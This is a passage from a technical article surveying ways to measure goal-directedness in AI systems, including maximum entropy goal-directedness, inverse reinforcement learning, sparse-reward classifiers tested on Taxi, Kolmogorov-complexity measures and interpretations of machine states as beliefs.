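where β, the *rationality parameter*, plays the same role as Ramachandran and Amir's α. Setting β to ln 2 gives a probability of 0.8, which matches the mouse. The average log-probability of its moves is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms).

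If the mouse always gets the cheese, the best β is infinite, the prediction is certain and the score is 0.69. A 60% success rate scores only 0.02 and a 90% rate scores 0.37, so the score isn't linear in the success rate.

These numbers measure evidence for the goal over random movement. At 0.19 nats, each run typically multiplies the odds by about 1.2, so twenty runs multiply them by nearly 50. By comparison, each run by a perfect mouse doubles them.

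### Rescaling, ties and goals out of reach

Replacing U with aU + b, for any nonzero a, leaves MEG unchanged. The most random policy that reaches utility u on the old scale is also the most random one that reaches au + b on the new scale, so the family of policies is the same. Doubling every utility just halves the best β. This is sensible because utilities have no natural unit or zero point.

Because the number a can be negative, a mouse that walks away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 for "wanting the cheese". MacDermott and colleagues accept this odd result because the score measures how unlikely the mouse's performance is to be an accident. For anyone who wants to distinguish this mouse from one that walks toward the cheese 80% of the time, they suggest making the score negative for any policy that does worse than random.

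MEG is never below zero, and a uniformly random policy scores zero. The maximum is the sum of ln N over all decisions, which a system reaches when it follows the only optimal policy (or the only worst one). Longer tasks therefore allow higher scores, so comparing raw scores between a short task and a long one makes little sense.

The score is lower when several policies are equally good. If the mouse on the three-by-three grid has exactly four moves and gets a utility of 1 for finishing on the cheese, six routes succeed, and the best prediction gives each a probability of 1/6. A mouse that always goes up, right, right and up performs perfectly but scores 4 ln 4 − ln 6 = 3.75, below the maximum of 4 ln 4 = 5.55. This seems right, since the goal explains why the mouse ends up at the cheese but not why it always takes that route.

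In the extreme case, the supposed goal is something the mouse can't affect, such as rain tomorrow. All policies then have the same expected utility, so the family contains only the uniformly random policy, and MEG is zero however the mouse behaves. For the same reason, every policy scores zero under a constant reward function, even though every policy is optimal for it.

A mouse that can't tell where the cheese is because its nose is blocked also scores zero. Every policy succeeds half the time, so its behaviour can't provide evidence that it wants cheese. MEG doesn't distinguish lack of ability from lack of interest, whereas *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates them by comparing a system's performance with what its capabilities would allow.

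### The connection with inverse reinforcement learning

The behavioural model comes from *maximum causal entropy IRL*. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) considers an observer who knows the averages of certain features of an agent's behaviour, such as how often it visits each kind of square. Many policies match the same averages, so Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest *causal entropy*, which is the sum of the uncertainty in each action given only what happened before it.

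This policy comes from a softened version of the usual recursive calculation of values. In the notation of Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with r for the reward, it is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[V(next state)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over actions a

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

V(s) depends on the values of all the actions, though an action much worse than the best contributes almost nothing. An ordinary planner would set V(s) to the value of the best action alone. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the algorithm adjusts the weights until the policy's average feature values match the observed averages.

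The word "causal" matters when an action's outcome is uncertain. As Gleave and Toyer explain, maximising the entropy of whole trajectories would also reward uncertainty about where an action leads. In their example, an agent chooses between a long, safe path to a goal and a risky shortcut. Maximising trajectory entropy can make the agent appear to favour the shortcut, almost as if it could control whether the risk pays off.

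Ziebart and colleagues also prove a guarantee that gives soft-optimal policies a better claim than mere convenience. Imagine an adversary who picks the agent's true policy from all those that match the observed averages, trying to make the observer's predictions as bad as possible. The maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case loss. The loss is the negative log-probability of the actions, the same quantity that MEG uses to score predictions. (This doesn't show that mice or people actually make soft-optimal mistakes, only that the assumption is a cautious one for an observer who knows nothing else.)

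The method also works on imperfect behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues generated five simulated helicopter flights of 100 steps each by adding noise to a controller designed for hovering. An earlier method performed poorly because it looked for a cost function that made the flights optimal, and no such function existed. The maximum causal entropy model produced a controller at least as good as the noisy flights. Researchers still use the approach. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) assumes soft-optimal behaviour, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the causal entropy principle to games with very many players.

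Maximum causal entropy IRL finds the weights that best explain a policy, but it wasn't designed to score a utility function proposed in advance. One could put the proposed function into the soft-optimal formula with β fixed at 1, but the score would depend on the scale of the utilities. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the average log-probability is −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with utilities of ±2, so merely doubling the utilities would make the mouse seem keener on the cheese. For the 80% mouse, the doubled utilities give −0.82, which is worse than guessing. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by constraining only expected utility and considering every level of it. Their version also works for utility functions that aren't weighted sums of features.

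### Leaving the utility function open

If the investigator knows only a class of possible utility functions, MEG is the highest score that any member achieves:

MEG for the class = max over U in the class of MEG_U(π)

The class can also consist of all functions of some chosen *target variables*. For the corridor mouse, the investigator only has to name T, whether the mouse gets the cheese, and the maximisation selects a function of T.

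MEG takes the maximum over a class of goals, so enlarging the class can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. Orseau and colleagues instead average over goals, so adding irrelevant ones dilutes the evidence for an agent. On the three-by-three grid, the goal "finish on the cheese" gives the mouse's habitual route a score of 3.75. A utility function that assigns 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the successive squares of that route, and 0 to every other square, makes that route the only optimal one and raises the score to 5.55. The mouse may care about those squares, or it may just have a habit. MEG doesn't penalize the more elaborate goal, so the investigator has to control complexity through the choice of class.

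The target variables must include something that the decision can affect, but they may include other things. MacDermott and colleagues mention agents that receive an instruction as part of their input. A robot that fetches whichever block it is told to, red or blue, has no consistent preference between blocks, so its goal can be detected only if the investigator includes the instruction among the targets.

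### Goals for next week and goals for tomorrow

Goals often concern the distant future, where an investigator can't easily check the results. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that helps with this. Suppose that some intermediate variables M screen off the decisions D from the target T, meaning that anyone who knows M learns nothing more about T from D. Then

MEG with respect to T ≤ MEG with respect to M

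The proof constructs a substitute goal. Take any utility function over T, and give each value m of the intermediate variables the utility that it leads to on average:

U_M(m) = Σ P(T = t | M = m) × U_T(t), summing over the values t

Every policy has the same expected utility under U_M as under U_T, so both produce the same family of maximum entropy policies. A goal about M can therefore predict any behaviour that a goal about T can. MacDermott and colleagues call the intermediate goals *pseudo-terminal* because behaviour alone can't distinguish them from terminal goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. They conclude that investigators don't need to look far ahead, because an agent pursuing a goal for next week will also seem to be pursuing one for tomorrow.

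That holds only if "tomorrow" includes everything relevant. Suppose the investigator records which end of the corridor the mouse reaches, but not where the cheese was. The mouse's final position comes between its move and getting the cheese, but a mouse that always gets the cheese ends up left and right equally often. Assuming that it prefers one end predicts its behavior no better than chance, so its MEG is zero with respect to position alone, compared with 0.69 with respect to getting the cheese. The theorem doesn't apply because the cheese's position also links the mouse's move to the outcome. Adding the cheese's position to the intermediate variables brings the MEG back to 0.69.

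### Searching by gradient

For a Markov decision process, MacDermott and colleagues compute MEG by repeated small improvements. With a known utility function, only β needs adjusting. The algorithm picks a starting β, calculates the soft-optimal policy, and compares its expected utility with the system's:

rate of change of the score with β = E_π[U] − E_β[U]

The procedure raises β if the system does better than the soft-optimal policy and lowers it if the system does worse. The score has only one peak as a function of β, so the procedure can't get stuck at a lower peak.

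In this formula, the score is zero at β = 0 for every system, and its slope in β depends on the system only through the expected utility E_π[U]. Two systems with the same expected utility therefore have the same known-utility MEG, however differently they behave. For example, a mouse that always finds the cheese on the left but finds it only 60% of the time on the right succeeds 80% of the time overall, so it scores 0.19, the same as a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time on each side. With a known utility function, MEG measures performance on a scale that reflects how hard it would be to do so well (or so badly) by chance.

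When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues use a neural network that takes a state and returns its utility. The algorithm adjusts the network's parameters along with β. In this case the score may have many peaks, and the search may stop at one that isn't the highest, so the result is a *lower bound* on how well the best function in the class predicts the behaviour.

### CliffWorld

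MacDermott and colleagues tried both algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With a probability of 0.3, wind blows the agent one square further up than its move would take it. Each step earns +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. The network for unknown utilities had one hidden layer of 256 units.

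One experiment varied the rate ε at which an otherwise optimal policy acts at random. The unknown-utility scores are averages over several runs of the search.

| Error rate ε | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
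| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the behaviour becomes random, apart from a tiny rise in the known-utility score at the end. The unknown-utility result is more reassuring, because a network with 256 hidden units might have found some peculiar goal that fitted even erratic movement, but it found no function of the state that predicted the behaviour much better than chance.

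The known-utility score is surprisingly low at the top of the table. An optimal policy scores 37.8 in this environment, so acting at random a tenth of the time removes more than nine tenths of the score. This is likely because random errors are as common beside the cliff as anywhere else, and errors there lose a lot of reward. A soft-optimal policy with a high β would almost never make those errors, so only a much more random member of the family matches the agent's poor average. The network can fit utilities under which the same mistakes lose little, which probably explains its score of 26.1.

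In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four, along the top row and the last column. The agent followed an optimal policy each time. The last column also gives the variation between runs.

| Length of goal region | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
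| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

Doing well is weaker evidence of a goal when more policies do well. Accordingly, MacDermott and colleagues say the known-utility score falls as the task gets easier. The score does fall by half overall, but it rises from 16.8 to 18.9 when the region grows from three squares to four.

The unknown-utility score stays between 32 and 35 because the optimal policy keeps heading for the nearest part of the goal region. Maps of where the agent spends its time show it aiming for the same few squares even when the region is four squares long. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the behaviour better than the broader reward that MacDermott and colleagues used to produce it, because fewer policies do well on the narrower function. The score is therefore a good guide here to whether the agent is pursuing anything,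 but the best-scoring function would be a misleading description of its goal.

The top row also shows that the lower bound can be loose, even in a world of only forty squares. The real reward is a function of the state, so a perfect search over all such functions would have scored at least 37.8, but the network averaged 34.3.

### What the investigator has to supply

MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. If the targets include the system's own actions and the class of functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that Shah's copying function fits everything. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that it wouldn't be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its output text. Leaving out a variable can lower the score, as with the mouse whose investigator ignored the cheese. Even the choice between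 recording "cheese or no cheese" and how much the mouse ate can change the score. They therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that any such measure can be objective.

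MEG compares a goal only with random movement, and a better choice of variables doesn't fix this weakness. Suppose Dennett's stone is modelled as able to move in four directions, and it falls twenty squares in twenty steps. A utility of 1 for reaching the bottom by then makes falling the only optimal policy, so the stone scores 20 ln 4 = 27.7, the highest score possible. The rule "always go down" would predict its path just as well, but MEG doesn't compare the goal with that rule. An investigator could reduce the score to zero by modelling the stone as having no alternatives, but that means deciding in advance that it makes no choices. A high MEG shows that behaviour is far from random in a way that some goal captures, but showing that the goal is the better explanation requires a comparison with devices, like that of Orseau and colleagues.

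*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton and colleagues, tries to exclude such cases by experiment. It treats a system as an agent if it adapts when the workings of its environment change. A stone fails this test because it would keep falling even if the reward for reaching the bottom disappeared. MacDermott and colleagues prefer MEG partly because it gives a degree instead of a yes or no, and partly because the earlier algorithm requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms". In the mouse example, that algorithm finds an agent only when those labels are present, although the causal models with and without them are essentially the same. But MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only in the situations that actually arise, and that the score may change when those situations do.

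Computing MEG also requires access to the environment. Recorded runs can stand in for the system's policy, but the family of maximum entropy policies depends on what other policies would have achieved, which the recordings don't show. The investigator must therefore be able to try different policies, which is easy in a simulated grid but much harder with a wild animal or a recommender system that already has users.

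The amount of computation is a further obstacle, because the algorithm has to recalculate soft-optimal behaviour after every adjustment. CliffWorld was small enough to run on a laptop, but MacDermott and colleagues expect that exact calculation may be intractable in large environments. They suggest estimating the values by sampling instead, which would make even the lower bound approximate.

They hope eventually to apply MEG to utility functions that take a neural network's hidden states as input, so that the measure uses more than behaviour. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) similarly fits a soft-optimal model that looks one step ahead and computes each state's value from the language model's internal activations.

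## Sparse and simple rewards in place of a utility function

MEG scores a policy by the goal that predicts it best, however elaborate that goal is. One way to avoid favouring elaborate goals is to draw goals at random and see how often they lead to the policy, since a random draw will hardly ever produce a goal tailored to one policy. Xu and Rivera (2024) take this approach in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, where they call a policy goal-directed if it is much more likely to come from optimising a random reward function than from choosing actions at random. They are most interested in sparse rewards, which they treat as the simple ones.

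### Three ways to draw a policy

Xu and Rivera start with an MDP that has no reward function, and with deterministic policies, which fix one action for each state. They compare three ways of generating such a policy:

- *Uniform policy sampling* picks an action for each state at random.
- *Uniform reward sampling* gives every state or transition a random reward between −1 and 1, then picks a policy that is optimal for those rewards.
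- *Uniform sparsity sampling* gives random rewards to only k of the states or transitions, leaves the others at or near zero, and again picks an optimal policy.

The range from −1 to 1 loses nothing, because rescaling a reward function doesn't change which policies are optimal. For systems that make mistakes, the last step can pick a policy that falls slightly short of the optimum. The score is a ratio:

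G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random policies)

A score of 1 is neutral, and a policy that is never optimal scores 0. Using sparse rewards in the numerator gives a stricter version of the score. Dividing the probability under sparse rewards by the probability under ordinary random rewards measures how sparse a policy's goals are, given that it has some. Sparse rewards should favour far-sighted policies, because a system has to take many steps before it reaches a reward.

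This is close to the agent-or-device test, with random policies in place of the devices. Xu and Rivera describe their version as a rough approximation and say the device mixture of Orseau and colleagues seems more elegant.

### A world with two states

Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move". There are four deterministic policies, so uniform policy sampling gives each a probability of ¼. If the rewards are on states, one state almost always has a higher reward than the other, and the best policy is to go to that state and stay there. Each state is better in half of the draws. The last column of the table shows the results when the rewards are on the four transitions instead, for a system that discounts the future very little.

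| In A | In B | Behaviour | G, rewards on states | G, rewards on transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | move | Heads for A and remains there | 2 | 1.42 |
| move | stay | Heads for B and remains there | 2 | 1.42 |
| move | move | Goes back and forth | 0 | 1.17 |
| stay | stay | Remains wherever it starts | 0 | 0 |

Sparse rewards give the same scores when the rewards are on states, because the world is too small for sparsity to make a difference. If only one state receives a reward, the other is worth zero, and the system still heads for whichever is worth more. Each state is the more valuable one half the time, as before.

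The third row shows that the score depends on what the rewards can describe. A sentry who walks between two posts is acting purposefully, but rewards on states can't single out that behaviour, just as they couldn't single out the mouse's circling. The sentry scores 0 with rewards on states and slightly more than 1 with rewards on transitions.

Random policies are also easy to beat, a weakness the ratio shares with MEG. Suppose a stone in a shaft of five squares could move up, move down or stay put, without leaving the shaft at either end. It would have 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 possible policies. A sufficiently patient system goes to the square with the highest reward and stays there, and the bottom square has the highest reward in a fifth of the draws. Falling to the bottom and staying there therefore scores (1/5) / (1/108) = 21.6.

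### From a classifier to a ratio

Estimating G by counting is impractical even in small worlds. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 4¹⁰ policies, just over a million, so one would have to draw and solve about a million reward functions to see a typical policy once. Which policies are optimal can also depend on very small differences in reward. In an example from Xu and Rivera, two routes from one state to another are equally good, and a tiny change to the rewards on one route rules out half of the optimal policies.

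They therefore estimate the reverse probability. Flip a coin, and generate a policy from random rewards if it lands heads and by uniform policy sampling if it lands tails. After many flips there are enough labelled examples to train a classifier, which takes a policy and returns the probability c that the coin landed heads. Because the coin is fair, the priors of ½ cancel in Bayes' rule:

c = P(π | random rewards) / [P(π | random rewards) + P(π | random policies)]

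Rearranging gives

G(π) = c / (1 − c)

In the two-state world, a perfect classifier shown the policy that heads for A would return ½ / (½ + ¼) = 2/3. The odds are then (2/3) / (1/3) = 2, which is the score in the table.

The last step magnifies errors near the ends of the scale, where an output of 0.99 gives a score of 99 and an output of 0.999 gives a score of 999. Xu and Rivera expect problems when policies are too easy to tell apart, and suggest splitting the comparison into smaller ones, for example by multiplying the sparse-to-random-reward ratio by the random-reward-to-random-policy ratio. They also propose intermediate ways of drawing policies, such as giving each state a random value and then finding rewards consistent with those values.

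The formula is exact only if the classifier uses everything about the policy. If the classifier is given only one summary feature, such as how many states the policy stays in, it returns the ratio for the whole group of policies that share that feature, so the score is only as meaningful as the feature.

### Ten thousand random worlds

Xu and Rivera first tried the method on 10,000 random MDPs with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Transitions were deterministic, and every state had at least one self-loop, an action that stayed in that state. They gave rewards to a random number of transitions, solved half of the MDPs and assigned random policies to the other half. The classifiers were a logistic regression and a small three-layer neural network.

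The most predictive feature was whether the policy took self-loops, followed by the number of states directly reachable from those it visited, and then how long it took to settle into a repeating cycle. Solved policies took fewer self-loops and kept more states within reach. Combining features improved accuracy by only about one to four percentage points, and the neural network did little better than the logistic regression.

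The result about self-loops has a simple explanation. If one action in four is a self-loop, a random policy stays put in two or three of the ten states. An optimal policy stays put only where it can reach nothing better, and there are usually very few such states.

Xu and Rivera take the results as evidence that their measure is connected with power-seeking, because Turner and colleagues had found that optimal policies tend to keep options open. The results support this less than they seem to, because the positive examples were optimal policies by construction, so any feature typical of optimal policies would predict the label. The experiment shows that a simple classifier can recognise optimal policies in worlds like these, but it doesn't show that such policies are the ones people would call goal-directed.

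The same classifiers and features failed to distinguish sparse rewards from ordinary random ones. The "sparse" draws often rewarded many transitions, since k was equally likely to be any number up to the total. With 40 state-action pairs, the average draw rewarded about half of them, and only one draw in ten rewarded four or fewer.

The shaft also illustrates what may be a deeper reason. A patient system with a different reward on every square heads for the square with the highest reward, just as it would if the other rewards were zero. Dense rewards then affect little besides the route, and a shaft offers no choice of route. So dense and sparse rewards can produce policies that look very similar, even in a fairly large world.

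Worlds with less structure caused a different problem. When Xu and Rivera made the outcomes of actions random and found optimal policies for 10,000 reward functions, no policy appeared more than three times. Optimal policies seemed to be spread almost evenly over all possible policies, and sparser rewards didn't change this. The pattern was similar but slightly weaker when each action had one fixed outcome, chosen at random. If the spread is even, every policy scores about 1 and the measure can't distinguish between them.

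That test could easily have missed a moderate difference, though. If these worlds also had about a million policies, and only a tenth of them could ever be optimal, those policies would have had a score of 10. The most frequent one would still probably have appeared only three or four times in 10,000 draws.

### The taxi that drove the wrong way

Xu and Rivera next used Taxi, a standard test environment in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives them to their destination. It has 500 states and six actions (moving in four directions, picking up and dropping off). They approximated optimal policies with Q-learning, which improves estimates of each action's value through trial and error. This risks teaching the classifier to recognise side effects of Q-learning. They could probably have avoided the risk, since an environment with 500 states is small enough to solve exactly.

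They trained 50 policies on random rewards for every state and 50 on sparse rewards, where only 1% of the states (five of them) had rewards of any size. Each policy trained for 10,000 episodes. The classifiers were graph neural networks, which take the layout of the states into account. This time the classifiers could tell the sparse-reward policies from the dense-reward ones, with a test loss below 0.2 after enough training, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

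However, the test sets were small, each containing at most about 20 of the 100 policies. Xu and Rivera also kept every classifier with a test loss under 0.6, which is only slightly better than guessing, so they used the test sets both to choose the classifiers and to evaluate them.

Xu and Rivera also ran the classifiers on ordinary taxis, which helps show what the classifiers had learned to detect. These taxis were trained on the environment's standard reward of +20 for a delivery, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off and −1 for any other step. The classifiers confidently labelled them dense, however long they had trained beyond the first few episodes, although one might expect a taxi with one obvious aim to look like a product of sparse rewards. Adding a tree search that looked ahead before each move made the ratings less confident but otherwise changed little. When Xu and Rivera altered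 policies by replacing about half of the actions that stayed put with actions that moved, the classifiers rated them even more firmly as dense.

Their explanation is that a taxi can collect the delivery reward only once, whereas a policy with a random reward on a state can park there and collect it repeatedly. Policies trained on sparse rewards therefore tend to park, and the classifiers probably learned to look for parking.

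*Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, an earlier account of the project, supports this. Its sparse rewards were only on terminal states, which end the episode, so a taxi couldn't earn reward by parking. Ordinary taxis looked sparse if they had trained for fewer than about 10,000 episodes, after which the rating declined. Changing the definition of a sparse reward therefore reversed the result for much the same kind of taxi.

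Xu and Rivera also tested policies that they had deliberately made incoherent, using John Wentworth's definition of coherence. On this definition, a policy is coherent over the long term if someone could assign values to the states, with no immediate payoffs, so that the policy always moves towards the highest value. A policy that goes in circles therefore fails. Xu and Rivera switched 70 to 80 actions in each trained taxi's policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops. *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* presented the results as matching intuition, but the later paper reports that the altered taxis scored about the same as the originals.

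They then swapped the actions in pairs throughout the policy, so that the taxi drove north instead of south, east instead of west, and tried to drop off when it should have picked up. The rating still didn't change. The swap is an imperfect test by itself, because a system that reliably avoids something can also have a goal, and MEG is designed to treat seeking and avoiding alike. But this objection doesn't apply to a taxi stuck in loops. Xu and Rivera conclude that the classifiers were measuring something else, such as how often a policy stays where it is.

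They considered whether Wentworth's definition might be at fault instead. For each action in a taxi's table of estimated values, they measured the gap between the action's value and the discounted value of the best action in the next state. With no immediate rewards, this gap should shrink to zero as the taxi learns, but it grew. That growth seems inevitable in Taxi, because a table that starts with all zeros has no gap, while in a fully trained table the gap equals the size of the immediate reward, which is 1 for an ordinary move and 10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off. The result therefore shows that Taxi has immediate rewards, but provides little evidence about which definition of coherence is better.

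Giving rewards to 10% of the states instead of 1% also made the classifiers rate all the test policies much closer to sparse. The tabular method therefore doesn't yet provide a stable scale for comparing policies, which is a reason for caution about its extension to language models.

### Counting bits instead of rewards

Vanessa Kosoy's measure, by contrast, judges simplicity by length of description and doesn't care how many rewards are zero. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. Roughly, a policy is agentic if it would take a long program to do as well as it does, but only a short one to specify what it is trying to do:

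g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

Here U is a utility function and M is a universal machine, whose Solomonoff prior serves as the system's beliefs about the world. The minimum is over all policies π′ that achieve at least as much expected utility as π, according to those beliefs. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, because no single pair U and M need attain it.)

Shah's copying function scores about zero at best on this measure, because it is about as long as the policy it copies, and that policy is always among the π′. Needless complication doesn't raise the score either. If a mouse reaches the cheese by an elaborate dance, a much shorter program that walks straight there does just as well, so the shorter program sets the minimum. The falling stone also scores close to zero, because "always go down" is already a very short program. In this respect the measure clearly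 improves on G and MEG, which the stone can satisfy.

A computable policy's score g is at most its own complexity plus a constant. Kosoy therefore suggests reading g as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. Nearly all the bits contribute in some computable policies, and the scores of such policies can be arbitrarily high. AIXI, an uncomputable agent that maximises expected utility under a Solomonoff prior, has an infinite score.

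Choosing a different programming language for the descriptions changes the score by at most a constant, but for small systems that constant may account for the whole score. Listing one of four moves for each of nine squares takes 18 bits, so a mouse on the three-by-three grid can score at most about 18 plus a constant, which could easily be larger than 18.

Kosoy also considers a variant that replaces the shortest program with a random one. Its score is the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn from a Solomonoff prior would do at least as well, minus K(U, M). Like MEG, this measures how hard it would be to do so well by chance, but here chance means a random program instead of random moves. Kosoy leaves open whether the variant always agrees with g up to a constant.

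None of this gives a procedure for measuring a real system. No program can calculate K for every input, because that would require knowing which shorter programs eventually halt. The expected utility can't be calculated either, because it depends on a Solomonoff prior, and the maximum is taken over infinitely many goals and machines. People in other fields approximate K with compression programs, but here that can only show that a policy's score is low, by finding a short description of the policy. A proof that the score is very high would also prove that the policy has no short description, and Gregory Chaitin showed that any given system of axioms can prove such statements only up to some fixed number of bits.

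A reader's comment on Kosoy's article raises the separate problem that some very capable optimisers may score low because optimisation algorithms are short. AlphaGo's policy network, for example, has a huge list of weights but a short goal. A short program that searches every possible continuation would play perfectly. It might take longer than the age of the universe, but K doesn't depend on running time. With "win at Go" as the goal, the network's score is therefore at most about the length of the search routine. The interpreter for agents limited the evidence in the agent-or-device test in the same way.

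The comment extends the argument to approximations of AIXI, which get better the longer they run. A program can specify an enormous running time in very few bits by using a fast-growing function, so even a very close approximation can be short. Kosoy agrees that the point is important and therefore regards the present version of the measure as a toy model. A realistic version would account for the amount of computation a program uses. According to the discussion of the article, the score also has an upper limit if the utility depends on only a finite number of steps, because some program of finite length is then optimal, and the high scores come from problems that no program can solve perfectly.

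Kosoy hopes the measure can also recover a system's goal, with the candidates being the utility functions that reach or come close to the maximum. Kosoy expects the answer for a rock to depend heavily on the programming language, because a rock has no natural utility function, but the answer for a highly agentic policy might be stable. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is exactly optimal, its computable utility function is unique up to local rescaling. Readers soon found a counterexample in which two functions differ only after an action the agent never takes. Kosoy now marks the original conjecture as false and suggests other versions might hold.

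### Is a sparse reward a simple one?

Sparsity is much easier to work with than description length, and researchers have long used it as a stand-in for simplicity. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, for example, describes the penalty in Ng and Russell's algorithm as a way to simplify the reward function.

This makes sense if the alternative is a table of unrelated numbers. Suppose there are 40 transitions, and each reward takes 8 bits to write down. A full table takes 320 bits. If only four transitions have rewards, it takes about 16 bits to say which ones and another 32 to give their values, for a total of about 48 bits.

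But the relationship breaks down when the numbers follow a pattern. Imagine a floor of a thousand by a thousand squares, with each square's reward equal to minus its distance from the cheese. All but one of the million rewards are nonzero, yet a short formula and the position of the cheese (about 20 bits) describe them all. Now put a reward of 1 on a hundred squares chosen at random and 0 everywhere else. This reward function is zero on 99.99% of the floor, but listing the rewarded squares takes about 1,470 bits. Uniform sparsity sampling treats the second function as a typical draw and would practically never produce the first, although the first is far simpler. (The distance reward leads to the same place as a single reward on the cheese, since potential shaping can make a sparse reward dense.)

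A reward can be easy to understand without being sparse. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) compares two ways of simplifying a reward function so that people can read it. One makes the rewards sparse, so that a person only has to look at the few that matter. The other makes them smooth by reducing the differences between successive rewards, so that a person can follow the trend. The distance reward is very smooth but far from sparse.

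Whether a reward counts as sparse also depends on how it is written down. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the simplest rewards that explain a soft-optimal policy, allowing the rewards to change over time. One of their methods minimises the number of times the reward function changes, which makes the list of changes sparse. Another minimises the number of underlying features that are combined to produce the rewards. The two methods can rank the same rewards differently. A reward function that alternates at every step between two fixed reward tables changes constantly but needs only two features, whereas one that changes three times, to an unrelated table each time, may need four. Neither method takes into account how many zeros the tables contain.

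These methods have a practical advantage over Kosoy's because an investigator can run them. Shehab and colleagues prove that their algorithm for finding the fewest changes is exact and takes polynomial time. It works backwards from the last step, extending each stretch of constant reward as far as the policy allows before starting another. Uniform sparsity sampling is similarly easy to run. However, someone has to decide in advance which states, changes or features to count.

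Xu and Rivera acknowledge this limitation and suggest replacing sparsity with some form of compressibility, perhaps based on what a neural network learns easily. They also think realistic rewards should depend on concepts instead of individual states. Their taxi example shows why replacing sparsity could matter. They call its standard reward "somewhat sparse", but it contains no zeros, since every ordinary step has a reward of -1. Adding 1 to every reward would turn most of them into zeros, and with discounting, the quickest delivery would still be the best policy. The goal "deliver the passenger quickly" is equally short with either reward.

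## Agents as systems whose states can be read as beliefs

A simple reward doesn't determine what a system will do, because behaviour also depends on beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give an example in which investigators know an agent's goal and all its past behaviour but still can't predict its next choice. A medical AI that chooses between two treatments has learned exactly how well each one works in its usual patients. Doctors then start giving patients another drug that fixes their blood pressure. One model of the disease that fits everything so far gives the first treatment a 20% success rate in these new patients and the second 80%. Another model fits equally well but gives the first treatment 80% and the second 40%. Investigators can't tell from the AI's past choices which model it uses. Levine notes that if they don't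 know the goal either, the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world.

One response is to look inside the system, which some researchers do by experiment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, decodes a language model's representation of a grid from its internal activations. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) ask the more basic question of when it makes sense to treat internal states as beliefs at all.

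### A switch that tracks a coin

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor start with a *machine*, which has a set of internal states, a set of inputs, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and input. An observer then supplies an *interpretation map*, which assigns to each internal state a probability distribution over some hidden feature of the world. The observer also supplies a model of how that feature changes and what inputs it produces.

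The interpretation is *consistent* if the assigned beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose that input s can move the machine from state y to state y′. Then for every possible value h of the hidden feature,

P(h and s, given the belief in y) = P(s, given the belief in y) × ψ(h | y′)

where ψ(h | y′) is the probability that the interpretation map gives to h when the machine is in state y′.

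Suppose someone flips a coin behind a screen in every round, and a sensor reports "heads" or "tails". A two-state switch goes up after a report of heads and down after a report of tails. The observer models the coin as fair and the sensor as right three times in four, and so interprets "up" as a 75% belief that the coin shows heads and "down" as a 25% belief.

To check this, suppose the next report is heads. Because the coin is freshly flipped, the probability that it shows heads is ½ before the report, whichever way the switch was pointing. The probability that the coin shows heads and the sensor reports heads is ½ × ¾ = 3/8. The probability of a heads report is 3/8 + ½ × ¼ = ½. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin shows heads after a heads report is therefore (3/8) / (1/2) = 75%, which is the belief assigned to "up". The calculation for tails is the same with the sides reversed,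 so the interpretation is consistent.

### What the condition rules out

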